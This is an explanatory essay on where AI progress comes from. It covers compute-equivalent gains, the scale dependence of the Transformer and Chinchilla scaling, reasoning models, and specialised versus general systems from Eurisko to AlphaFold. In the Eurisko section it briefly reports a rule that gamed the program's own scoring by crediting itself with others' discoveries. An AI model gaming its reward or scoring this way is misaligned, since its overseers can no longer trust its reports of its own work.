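With Hoffmann's constants, a model with one billion parameters (N) trained on 20 billion tokens (D) has a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54, or 2.58. Making both the model and its data ten times larger lowers the loss to 1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28, or 2.13. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the second model uses a hundred times as much compute to halve the avoidable loss, the part above 1.69, from 0.89 to 0.44. If model and data grow in the best proportion, the avoidable loss falls as a power of compute, C^(−k), where a larger k means the loss falls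 faster as compute grows.

The *compute-equivalent gain* of an innovation is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss. If the old method needs 3 × 10^18 FLOP to reach that loss and the new one needs 10^18, the gain is 3×. The gain is the same at every scale if the innovation leaves k unchanged, but grows with the amount of compute if the innovation raises k. An innovation that raises k is called a *scale-dependent innovation*.

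### The estimate of a 22,000-fold gain

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the rate of progress that later experiments set out to explain. They collected results on the same standard texts for over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, few of which they ran themselves. They extended the scaling law by assuming that better methods make each parameter and each token more effective by a constant percentage every year, then looked for the percentages that best fitted the data.

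In the preferred version of the model, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Combining the ten best versions gave 7.8 months. If that pace held from 2014 to 2023, the compute requirement halved about 14 times, a gain of about 22,000×. Other researchers often date this gain to 2012–2023, the period the data cover. Because the gains compound, a small change in the halving time changes the total a lot. A halving time of 8.4 months would give only about 11,000× from 2014 to 2023.

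Ho and colleagues themselves called the extrapolation naive. No two models in their data differ in efficiency by anywhere near 22,000×, and their method cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. They also warned that it ignores scale dependence. In 2025 Parker Whitfill criticised the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, later wrote in a review for Epoch AI that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than the paper estimated.

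On its face, the estimate favours the toolkit view, since a steady halving every eight months looks like the work of many people making many small improvements. From the same data, Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer contributed a gain of 7.2×, with an interval of 3.3× to 45.7×. On a logarithmic scale, that leaves about four-fifths of the total gain to everything else.

### Replacing one part at a time

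In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find the sources of the 22,000× efficiency gain. They published their first results in November 2025 and later revised them.

They began with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part at a time with an older version, retuned the *learning rate* (the size of the adjustments to the weights during training), and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The table gives the gain from each newer part in the revised results.

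| Newer part | What it does | Gain over the older part |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Determines how units respond to their input | 1.17× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position coding | Keeps track of word order | 1.44× |
| Normalising before each block instead of after it | Keeps signals at a workable size | 1.87× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | Does the same rescaling more simply | 1.09× |
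| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Calculates the adjustments to the weights | 1.67× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the size of the adjustments during training | Under 1.05× |

None of these changes alone doubled efficiency, and their gains did not multiply in the way the usual theory assumes. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer that combined the older activation function, normalisation, position coding and schedule. If the individual gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

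They found the same pattern when they compared the modern Transformer with an *LSTM* (long short-term memory network), the design that dominated language modelling before 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can access all the earlier tokens directly. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from switching from LSTM to Transformer, gives 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

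Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The result might drive worse than the original Model T, because the other parts do not suit the engine. Someone who tested each part this way would overestimate how much each one had contributed to progress. The combined figures are also uncertain. When the researchers compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the two gains were 2.7× and 5.9×.

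Three important kinds of innovation were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. These were gains of about 2× from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, about 3× from better data, and about 1.6× from better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product of these three gains and 7.9× is about 76×. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is 290 times larger.

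### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains depend on scale. They trained modern and retro Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, then fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute.

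The exponent k was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers improve with compute at nearly the same rate, so the changes that separate them help about equally at every size. The LSTM improves more slowly, so its disadvantage grows with compute.

If the avoidable loss at training compute C is a·C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and b·C^(−0.093) for the Transformer, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute C. Dividing this by C gives the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain, which is proportional to C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

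The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew even within the small range of the experiment. To match the loss that a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To match the loss that the Transformer reaches with roughly 30 times that compute, the LSTM needed 29 times as much as the Transformer. Extrapolating the curves to the compute that developers were using in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77×.

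The other scale-dependent innovation is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with more compute to use most of it for larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate, so each would roughly triple with ten times the compute. Their correction became known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained to demonstrate it.

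Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction, assuming Hoffmann's scaling law is correct. Their formula gives about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18× at 10^24. They don't know which rule model developers actually followed, so the historical effect may have been smaller.

### Dividing up the total

Gundlach and colleagues extended all their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the Transformer accounts for a 352× efficiency gain, Chinchilla scaling for 3.7×, and everything else they included for about 2.6×. That last figure is close to the product of the 2× they assumed for mixture-of-experts models and the 1.33× they measured between the retro and modern Transformers. The three gains multiply to about 3,360×, allowing for rounding.

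The gains multiply, so their shares of the total have to be calculated from logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The base-2 logarithm of a gain is the number of doublings it contains.

| Source of the gain | Gain | Doublings | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
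| Total | 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent innovations together account for 88% of the doublings. The gains were far less concentrated in Ho and colleagues' analysis of published results, where the Transformer accounted for a fifth.

The earlier estimate of 22,000× is 14.4 doublings, which leaves 2.7 doublings, or a factor of about 6.5, unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisation, a long tail of innovations they did not study, or errors in their own exponents could account for the difference. Mixture-of-experts models may also explain part of it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from these models grows with compute, to about 7× at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20× at 10^20 in the other. A gain of 7× instead of 2× would cut the unexplained factor from 6.5 to about 1.9 and make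 the total depend even more on innovations that need scale.

### How reliable the division is

The largest weakness is the extrapolation to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM runs. Nobody has trained an LSTM near that scale to check the prediction, and the biggest models in the experiment had fewer than 30 million parameters. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic and noted that the scale dependence might itself change with scale.

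Small errors in an exponent become large errors when the curves are extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's by 25% in each direction while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where they had measurements. The total gain then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Without that fixed point, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent innovations accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the conclusion that a few innovations dominate is much better supported than the estimate of 3,360×.

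Both conclusions assume that the LSTMs got a fair test. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have put very little effort into scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTMs could narrow the difference. Something similar happened with plain gradient descent, which researchers long thought was inherently bad at training Transformers until others found settings that nearly closed the gap.

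The division also covers only innovations up to the first half of 2023, and only their effect on loss. Steven Byrnes largely accepted the division in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), but argued that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of how Ho and colleagues measured progress. In his example, developers switch to the Transformer in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold in that time, the method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms had stayed the same.

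Byrnes guessed that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer, have made models less than 10× more efficient in total. His first guess was 3× to 5× on top of Chinchilla scaling, but he raised it after readers objected. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and claimed that one of them, the Muon optimiser, gave about a 2× gain by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these innovations fell outside the period they had studied.

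As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy put the cost of training at about $43,000 for GPT-2 and $73 for nanochat, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes suggested that the drop could come from 6× cheaper hardware, 5× better learning algorithms, 2.5× better use of the hardware and 8× better data. These factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses, so they show only that his account is possible.

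Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a wider mix of sizes. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes him as writing that every leading company regularly finds innovations worth about 1.2×, sometimes finds one worth 2×, and occasionally finds one worth 10×. It takes about thirteen gains of 1.2× to equal one of 10×, so we can't tell from his description which size contributes more. In the same passage, Amodei guessed that the total gain was about 4× a year. Byrnes suspected that this figure includes some software work that only keeps larger clusters of chips running efficiently, but he admitted that Amodei knows far more than he does about training language models.

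### Better data or better models

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments could not measure the effect of better data. They mention a September 2026 experiment by Patel and Han as a sign that newer data may have mattered more than they assumed.

Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of publicly known methods and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025. The oldest method was GPT-2's, and the newest was that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest text collection contained about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest collection contained pages that a trained classifier had selected as useful from a much larger part of the web. Each run used between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, and Patel and Han scored the models on ten sets of fairly easy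 questions, most of them multiple-choice.

At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a gain of 12×, and six years of better model design and training methods gave 3.7×. When Patel and Han changed both together, they measured an improvement of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, compared with the 44× expected from multiplying the separate gains. As in Gundlach's experiments, combining separately measured improvements would exaggerate the total.

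Their results are noisy because scores on questions vary more from run to run than loss does, and because they trained only one model for each combination in their main comparison. They also caution that data quality may matter less for large models. A small model benefits from carefully chosen text because it has little capacity, while a large one needs so much text that aggressive filtering leaves too little. Forethought cites a paper that found the same problem and concluded that, with enough compute, not filtering at all is best. Patel and Han add that many changes to model design helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that a comparison of small runs cannot measure.

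The two experiments can both be right because they compare different things. Gundlach's largest gain comes from replacing the LSTM, whereas every model that Patel and Han trained was already a Transformer. Both experiments found fairly small gains from later design changes. They also measured success differently. Loss on a fixed collection of text depends mostly on how well a model learns that text, while scores on questions also depend on whether the training text contains similar facts and reasoning, so better training text can raise those scores a lot. Patel and Han's results would also not show any advantage that appears only at large scale, because 10^19 FLOP is about 1,300 times less than the level at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their total.

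Better data is mostly content in Hanson's sense. Researchers collect more pages, remove the worst ones, and pay experts to write examples for particular tasks. If most recent gains came from better data, progress since the Transformer fits the toolkit view better than the few-insights view. Ho leans partly this way in his review for Epoch AI. He found it hard to believe that design changes could explain the efficiency gains since GPT-2. He also noted that models had continued to improve over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale dependence but could be explained by better data.

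*Distillation*, a general method in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, accounts for part of the gain from data. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and needed only 3% of the larger model's training compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, which gives rivals a way to catch up. But someone has to train the larger model first, so distillation doesn't by itself produce a more capable model.

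### Reasoning models

The clearest recent candidate for a compact innovation is a training method applied after pre-training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first *reasoning model*. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train it to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. The idea takes a sentence to describe, and for early reasoning models it probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

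Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of a developer's ordinary models, finds the point on the curve that matches the reasoning model's score, and compares the compute at that point with the compute used by the ordinary model underlying the reasoning model. For o1 and GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on, the gain was about 9× on graduate-level science questions. Across several models and tests, the estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×.

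Roughly half of that gain came from the new training and half from letting the model think for longer. Longer thinking costs money every time someone uses the model. With extended thinking, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens per question. A 10× gain in equivalent training compute may therefore mean a much smaller gain in useful work for the same money, unless the cheaper model could not do the task at all.

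The benefit was broad but uneven. Scores rose by more than five percentage points on most of the tests that Epoch AI examined, but showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of them. Gains were large in competition mathematics and small in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. A computer can easily check an answer in mathematics, which makes it easier to reward good reasoning. Tests also tend to have checkable answers, so the average gain in ordinary work may be smaller than the gain on tests.

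The estimates rest on few data points and on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. They also can't be compared with the 352× estimate for the Transformer, because they are based on test scores instead of loss and start from a modern model. Even so, a tenfold gain from one idea, seven years after the Transformer, is evidence that there were still large innovations to find.

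This innovation probably depended on scale too, although nobody has measured how much. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successes, so a model too weak to solve any of its practice problems learns nothing from them. Forethought cites studies in which small models stopped improving much earlier than large ones. Ho thinks reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. The idea became valuable once ordinary pre-training had produced models good enough to benefit from it.

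### When a large idea pays off

The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling are both compact ideas. A few equations describe the Transformer, and Chinchilla scaling is a rule for dividing training compute between model size and data. If the extrapolation is roughly right, these two ideas supplied most of the efficiency that language models gained in pre-training up to 2023. This strongly supports the claim that a few ideas can dominate progress in AI, but it is much weaker evidence that such an idea produces a sudden leap.

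Most of the Transformer's 352× efficiency gain came in the years after Google researchers introduced it in 2017, as developers spent more on compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year without any new discovery, if compute grows as fast as it has for notable models. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the same series of models has a constant gain of 2× and so shows no progress over time. Measured efficiency can therefore improve smoothly either because researchers keep finding small ideas or because developers spend more on compute after one large idea.

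The benefits also go mainly to developers who can afford large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a laboratory limited to 10^16 FLOP per training run would have gained only about 20× from the algorithms they studied, less than the 32× or so from ten years of cheaper hardware. Using figures from the first version of the paper, Forethought finds a gain of 21,400× by 2025 with compute growing as it actually did, but only 155× if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Growing compute probably inflates the estimates of research feedback in the same way.

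A laboratory that can run only small experiments may not recognise an innovation that would save a lot of compute at larger scales. At 10^20 FLOP, Chinchilla scaling saved less than a fifth of the compute, and Byrnes suggests that developers missed it until 2022 partly because it had made so little difference before then. Some older designs are more efficient than the Transformer at very small scales. Conversely, many innovations look good in small experiments but fail in large ones, according to an OpenAI researcher whom Ho quotes.

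This counts against Yudkowsky's picture of a small project that privately finds a few insights and overtakes everyone else. If its insights were like these, the project would need enormous compute to learn how valuable they were, and more to benefit from them. Byrnes nevertheless expects a future kind of AI that needs little compute or training data, and he thinks the history of language models makes a sudden takeoff by such a system somewhat more likely. He interprets that history as showing that researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach allows, so a new approach could also reach its full power quickly. He does not consider this strong evidence, and no existing system is an example of the kind of AI he expects.

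Scale dependence could still cause a sudden jump in efficiency if an important idea were discovered late. If nobody had thought of the Transformer until 2023, and developers had meanwhile spent just as much on LSTMs, switching would have increased efficiency several hundredfold at once. An idea that is still undiscovered today could have a similar effect, and the jump would be larger the later it was found. But Forethought points out that such an idea would also become easier to find as its advantage grew. If the full advantage were a thousandfold, even a poor implementation might be a hundred times better than the existing method, so several developers would probably notice it at about the same time.

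A very large compute-equivalent gain is not an equally large productivity advantage. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, 3,360 times more compute only halves the avoidable loss. That reduction may be the difference between a model that writes broken sentences and one that can hold a job, or it may hardly matter for a given task. Scaling laws for loss don't predict which, so estimating the effect on useful work requires evidence about what the systems can do.

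## Specialised and general AI systems compared

Comparing finished systems built on different principles gives more direct evidence about abilities than loss does. If the toolkit view is right, systems with many specialised parts should keep their lead as tasks get broader. If most ability comes from a few general methods, simpler learning systems should catch up and then adapt to new tasks with little extra engineering.

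### Eurisko, Cyc and Watson

The oldest case in the debate is Eurisko, which Doug Lenat began writing at Stanford University in 1976. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how the program stored each idea as a box with labelled slots, one of which held a number for the idea's worth. The program altered and combined ideas, tried out the results, and adjusted the numbers. It stored its own rules of thumb for making discoveries in the same form, so it could change those too.

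In 1981 Lenat entered Eurisko in the American championship of Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of up to 100 spaceships within a fixed budget. He gave it descriptions of 146 concepts from the game, such as acceleration and various guns. Over some 10,000 simulated battles, it developed a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. Most human players brought about twenty lightly armoured ships with one enormous gun each. Eurisko won easily, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

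It is unclear how much of this Eurisko did by itself. Lenat read its results each morning, encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes, and he gave himself 60% of the credit. A contributor to the forum discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS Win* thought that even 40% for Eurisko was probably too much, because Lenat was promoting his software. The program could also go badly wrong when left alone. One rule it invented only found the most valuable new ideas and listed itself as their creator.

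Lenat's earlier program AM had rediscovered prime numbers from basic set theory, but after its first 200 discoveries the share of good ones fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat designed Eurisko to avoid this by inventing new rules of thumb, but it eventually ran out of new discoveries too. He concluded that such programs stall because they have too little knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand as logical statements that a program could reason with. He expected that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

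Hanson thought in 2008 that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would import Cyc's. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English word in such a system with a meaningless symbol and testing what it could still do. He thought Cyc might still be able to count, but would turn out to contain no knowledge of the real world. Liu writes in *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, that it took 40 years, $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce 30 million rules, without any evidence of general intelligence. This is about 15,000 rules per person-year, or 60 per working day.

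Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies and explain the reasoning behind each choice. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) shows that some researchers still want a resource of this kind. Lenat may have been right that machines needed more knowledge, but wrong about how they would acquire it. Later large language models learned much of the same common sense from ordinary text, without Cyc's rules.

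IBM's Watson is the best example of a successful toolkit. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown et al., 2010) describes more than 100 techniques for analysing language, finding possible answers and weighing evidence. For each clue in the US quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Watson generated several hundred candidate answers, discarded most of them after a quick check, and searched for evidence about the remaining hundred or so. More than 50 programs then scored the evidence. For a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon in 1974, a program that counted matching words could not distinguish Nixon from Ford, but one that analysed the grammar could identify who had pardoned whom.

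The learned part of Watson was mainly the method for combining the scores into one level of confidence. Four people had worked for six years on IBM's previous question-answering program, but after a month of adaptation it got only 13% of *Jeopardy!* clues right. About twenty researchers then rebuilt nearly everything over three years. They reported that "no one algorithm dominates", as Hanson would expect. According to *Building the Watson Team* (Ferrucci, 2013), Watson "soundly defeated" two human champions in January 2011.

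### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games. It has one neural network, which takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations, which gives better move probabilities than the network alone. After each game, training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the final result, which improves the next search.

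DeepMind supplied the rules of Go, the search procedure, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect the game. The program learned everything else by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The table gives DeepMind's ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%.

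| Program | Knowledge from people, beyond the rules | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo as it played Lee Sedol | Expert games and hand-designed features of the board | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | The same, with a newer network and training method | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | None | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | None | 3,055 |

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side of the debate. DeepMind had discarded the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries and got a stronger program, with a simpler design than before. In about two years, one laboratory had taken Go from a game in which no program could threaten a professional to one in which people could no longer compete. Yudkowsky had expected such speed only from AI that improved itself.

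The ratings support him more on architecture than on human knowledge. Most of the gain, 1,119 points, came between the first two rows, while DeepMind was still using expert games. Discarding human knowledge added at most the remaining 327 points. In separate experiments, DeepMind found that two compact changes had very large effects. Using a newer type of network added about 600 points, and merging two networks into one added about another 600. The last row shows how much the program also depended on search, a procedure that people had designed.

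Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. In his experience, software for broad problems combines many such tools in complicated ways, and the details matter more than the tools. He had answered similar claims about Go in *How Different AGI Software* by saying that big innovations are rare, and he repeated this in 2018 with his comparison to earthquakes.

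DeepMind soon showed that the method also worked for other games. AlphaZero, a version without the assumption about symmetry, used it for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training and the leading shogi program after two. In a 1,000-game match reported in 2018, it beat Stockfish 155 times, lost six games and drew the rest. Programmers had spent decades refining the rules by which chess programs judge a position, and AlphaZero used none of them. Its successor, MuZero, learned to predict the effects of moves, so its search did not need the rules of the game.

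The short training times required an enormous amount of computation. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate AlphaZero's practice games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in training, about 110 times as many as a person could play in 60 years at two games a day. One reader of Yudkowsky's post estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish in their first match, and that Stockfish might have gained about 240 Elo points on equally powerful hardware, enough to explain the result. The estimate is rough because it treats operations on very different chips as equal.

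Later work on both games used specialised knowledge again. In 2019 David Wu published KataGo, a Go program that learns by self-play but needed about 50 times less computation than a comparable copy of AlphaZero. In his tests, six of his changes each made training 1.25 to 1.65 times as efficient, and together they made it about nine times as efficient. The two that relied on knowledge of Go contributed a factor of about 2.6. In chess, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020, kept their very fast search, and eventually removed the last of the handwritten rules for judging positions. The programs that did best in this period combined the one large idea that had changed the field with many smaller improvements, some specific to the game.

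### One model for many language tasks

Go and chess require no knowledge of the outside world, so language is a better test of generality. For a long time, each language task had its own programs. A translation system might have separate components for matching words, choosing phrases, ordering them and checking fluency. A parser, which works out a sentence's grammatical structure, was a separate program that other systems used as a first step. Question-answering systems such as Watson contained several parsers.

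General methods replaced these programs in stages. In 2014 Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at Google trained a network designed for translation to output grammatical structure instead. It did about as well as the best dedicated parsers, though it learned from millions of sentences that existing parsers had labelled. In 2016 Google Translate began to replace its phrase-based system with a single neural network, which cut errors by about 60% on several major language pairs. In 2018 Google's BERT set new records on eleven language tasks using the same pretrained network, with little more than a small extra layer and some further training for each.

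OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could perform tasks without further training on them. Users described a task in ordinary words, usually with some examples, and the model continued the text. On a well-known set of trivia questions, it answered 71% correctly without looking anything up, compared with 68% for a system that could search Wikipedia and had trained on such questions. On questions that people had typed into Google, it scored 30%, compared with 45% for the same specialised system. It translated fairly well into English but poorly from English into other languages. For English to Romanian, it scored 21 on a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations, compared with about 39 for the best specialised system.

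Later general models closed much of this gap. In the 2024 round of the main annual translation contest, they were among the best systems for most language pairs. Some of their strongest competitors were general models with extra training in translation. Specialisation now usually meant a small addition to a general model.

Hanson agreed in 2017 that evidence of AI systems getting more capable over a long period without getting more complicated would be highly relevant to the dispute. GPT-2 and GPT-3 come close to providing it. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but almost the same design, and it could do many tasks that GPT-2 could not. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made this comparison in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Unlike the Go system, though, these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so in Hanson's terms they have a simple architecture and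 vast content.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from such cases in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but search and learning methods that could use more computation eventually overtook these programs. Sutton also wrote that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods for finding and storing that complexity. His view is close to the intermediate position, in which a simple learning method produces a complicated mind.

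The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people still build in their knowledge, but in different places. Image-recognition networks, for example, are usually designed on the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton's argument also depends on computation getting much cheaper. On a fixed budget, specialised knowledge can be very useful, as KataGo showed. And even if Sutton is right about which methods win in the long run, we can't infer from that whether another method as powerful as search or learning remains to be found.

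### The Olympiads

In July 2024 DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that applied the rules of geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language. The systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the solutions. Some solutions took minutes and others up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

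A year later, general reasoning models did better under stricter conditions. An advanced version of DeepMind's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Gemini's work, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its model's.

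DeepMind had given Gemini a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on how to approach the Olympiad, so the system was not entirely general. A specialised system, Aristotle from the company Harmonic, also solved five of the problems that year, with proofs in Lean that a computer could verify.

The software around a model also mattered a lot. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang tested the public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same six problems. When they chose the best of 32 attempts, it earned about 32% of the points. They then added a procedure that had the model repeatedly criticise and correct its own proofs, and by their own assessment it solved five of the problems.

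OpenAI's experience with programming contests is a cleaner comparison, because one developer tried both approaches on the same problems. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, it gave a version of its o1 model extra training in programming, and its engineers designed a strategy by hand. Under this strategy, the system split each problem into parts, generated up to 10,000 programs for each part, grouped those that behaved alike and chose which to submit. It scored 213 points under the contest's rules. OpenAI later tested its next model, o3, on the same problems without that strategy, and it scored 396, above the gold threshold of about 360. According to OpenAI, o3 had learned by itself to check its work, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing the answers.

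In this case, a better general model made a piece of careful engineering unnecessary within months, which shows that general methods can replace specialised tricks. It isn't evidence of a new insight, because the better model came from more of the same kind of training that had produced o1.

### Where specialised parts still help

Predicting the shapes of proteins is the clearest success for a specialised design. In a 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median accuracy score of 92 out of 100, far ahead of every other entry. Its designers built in a lot of knowledge about proteins. The program compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives, because parts that evolve together often touch each other. Its network also has steps that encourage the distances among any three parts to be geometrically consistent.

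Researchers at Meta tested a more general approach in 2022. They trained a language model on protein sequences as if they were text and used it instead of comparing each protein with its relatives. Their program was much faster than AlphaFold 2, but on the proteins from the 2020 contest it scored 0.68 out of 1 on a measure of overall shape, compared with 0.85 for AlphaFold 2.

General methods have been replacing specialised parts here too. AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced one such part with the method behind many image generators, and the new system also handles DNA and many drug molecules. In 2025 researchers at Apple came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy with a mostly standard Transformer. It learned largely from about nine million structures predicted by earlier programs, much as the translation network had learned to parse from the output of older parsers. Both general systems relied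 on specialised ones for training data, so the general method was less self-sufficient than it looks.

A general system can also use specialised tools. OpenAI reported in 2025 that o3 scored 89% on a set of competition mathematics problems without tools and 98% when it could run Python. An older model, GPT-4o, gained more from web search. It correctly answered 38% of a set of short factual questions from memory, while a version with search answered 90%. A calculator or search engine does its narrow job more cheaply and reliably than a neural network, so there is little reason to make the network do it.

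ARC-AGI-3 is a more recent example. It is a set of small interactive games without instructions, in which players must work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The scores differed because of the *harness*, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts at a task. The model scored 62.7% on a standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare developers, and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model as it works.

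The model was the same for both scores. The better harness may be closer to a compact, general improvement than to a specialised part, because keeping track of a long task is useful for many kinds of work besides these games. Counting it as a specialised part would instead support the toolkit view. The result also fits the case in which one weak component holds back all the others. A difference in performance between two systems may therefore come from how well the surrounding software handles memory, and not only from how their models think.

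### Drexler's services

If useful AI consists of models, tools and software working together, general capability may not need a single general system. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed this in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He described *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some of these services would develop new ones, so the collection could learn to do any task even though no single system had general ability or goals of its own.

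Drexler's model resembles Hanson's economy of many specialised contributions, but progress need not be slow, because AI research services could improve all the other services. It also allows for general building blocks, such as one kind of neural network that developers use in thousands of products. The model predicts that a system built for surgery will do surgery better or more cheaply than a system built to do everything.

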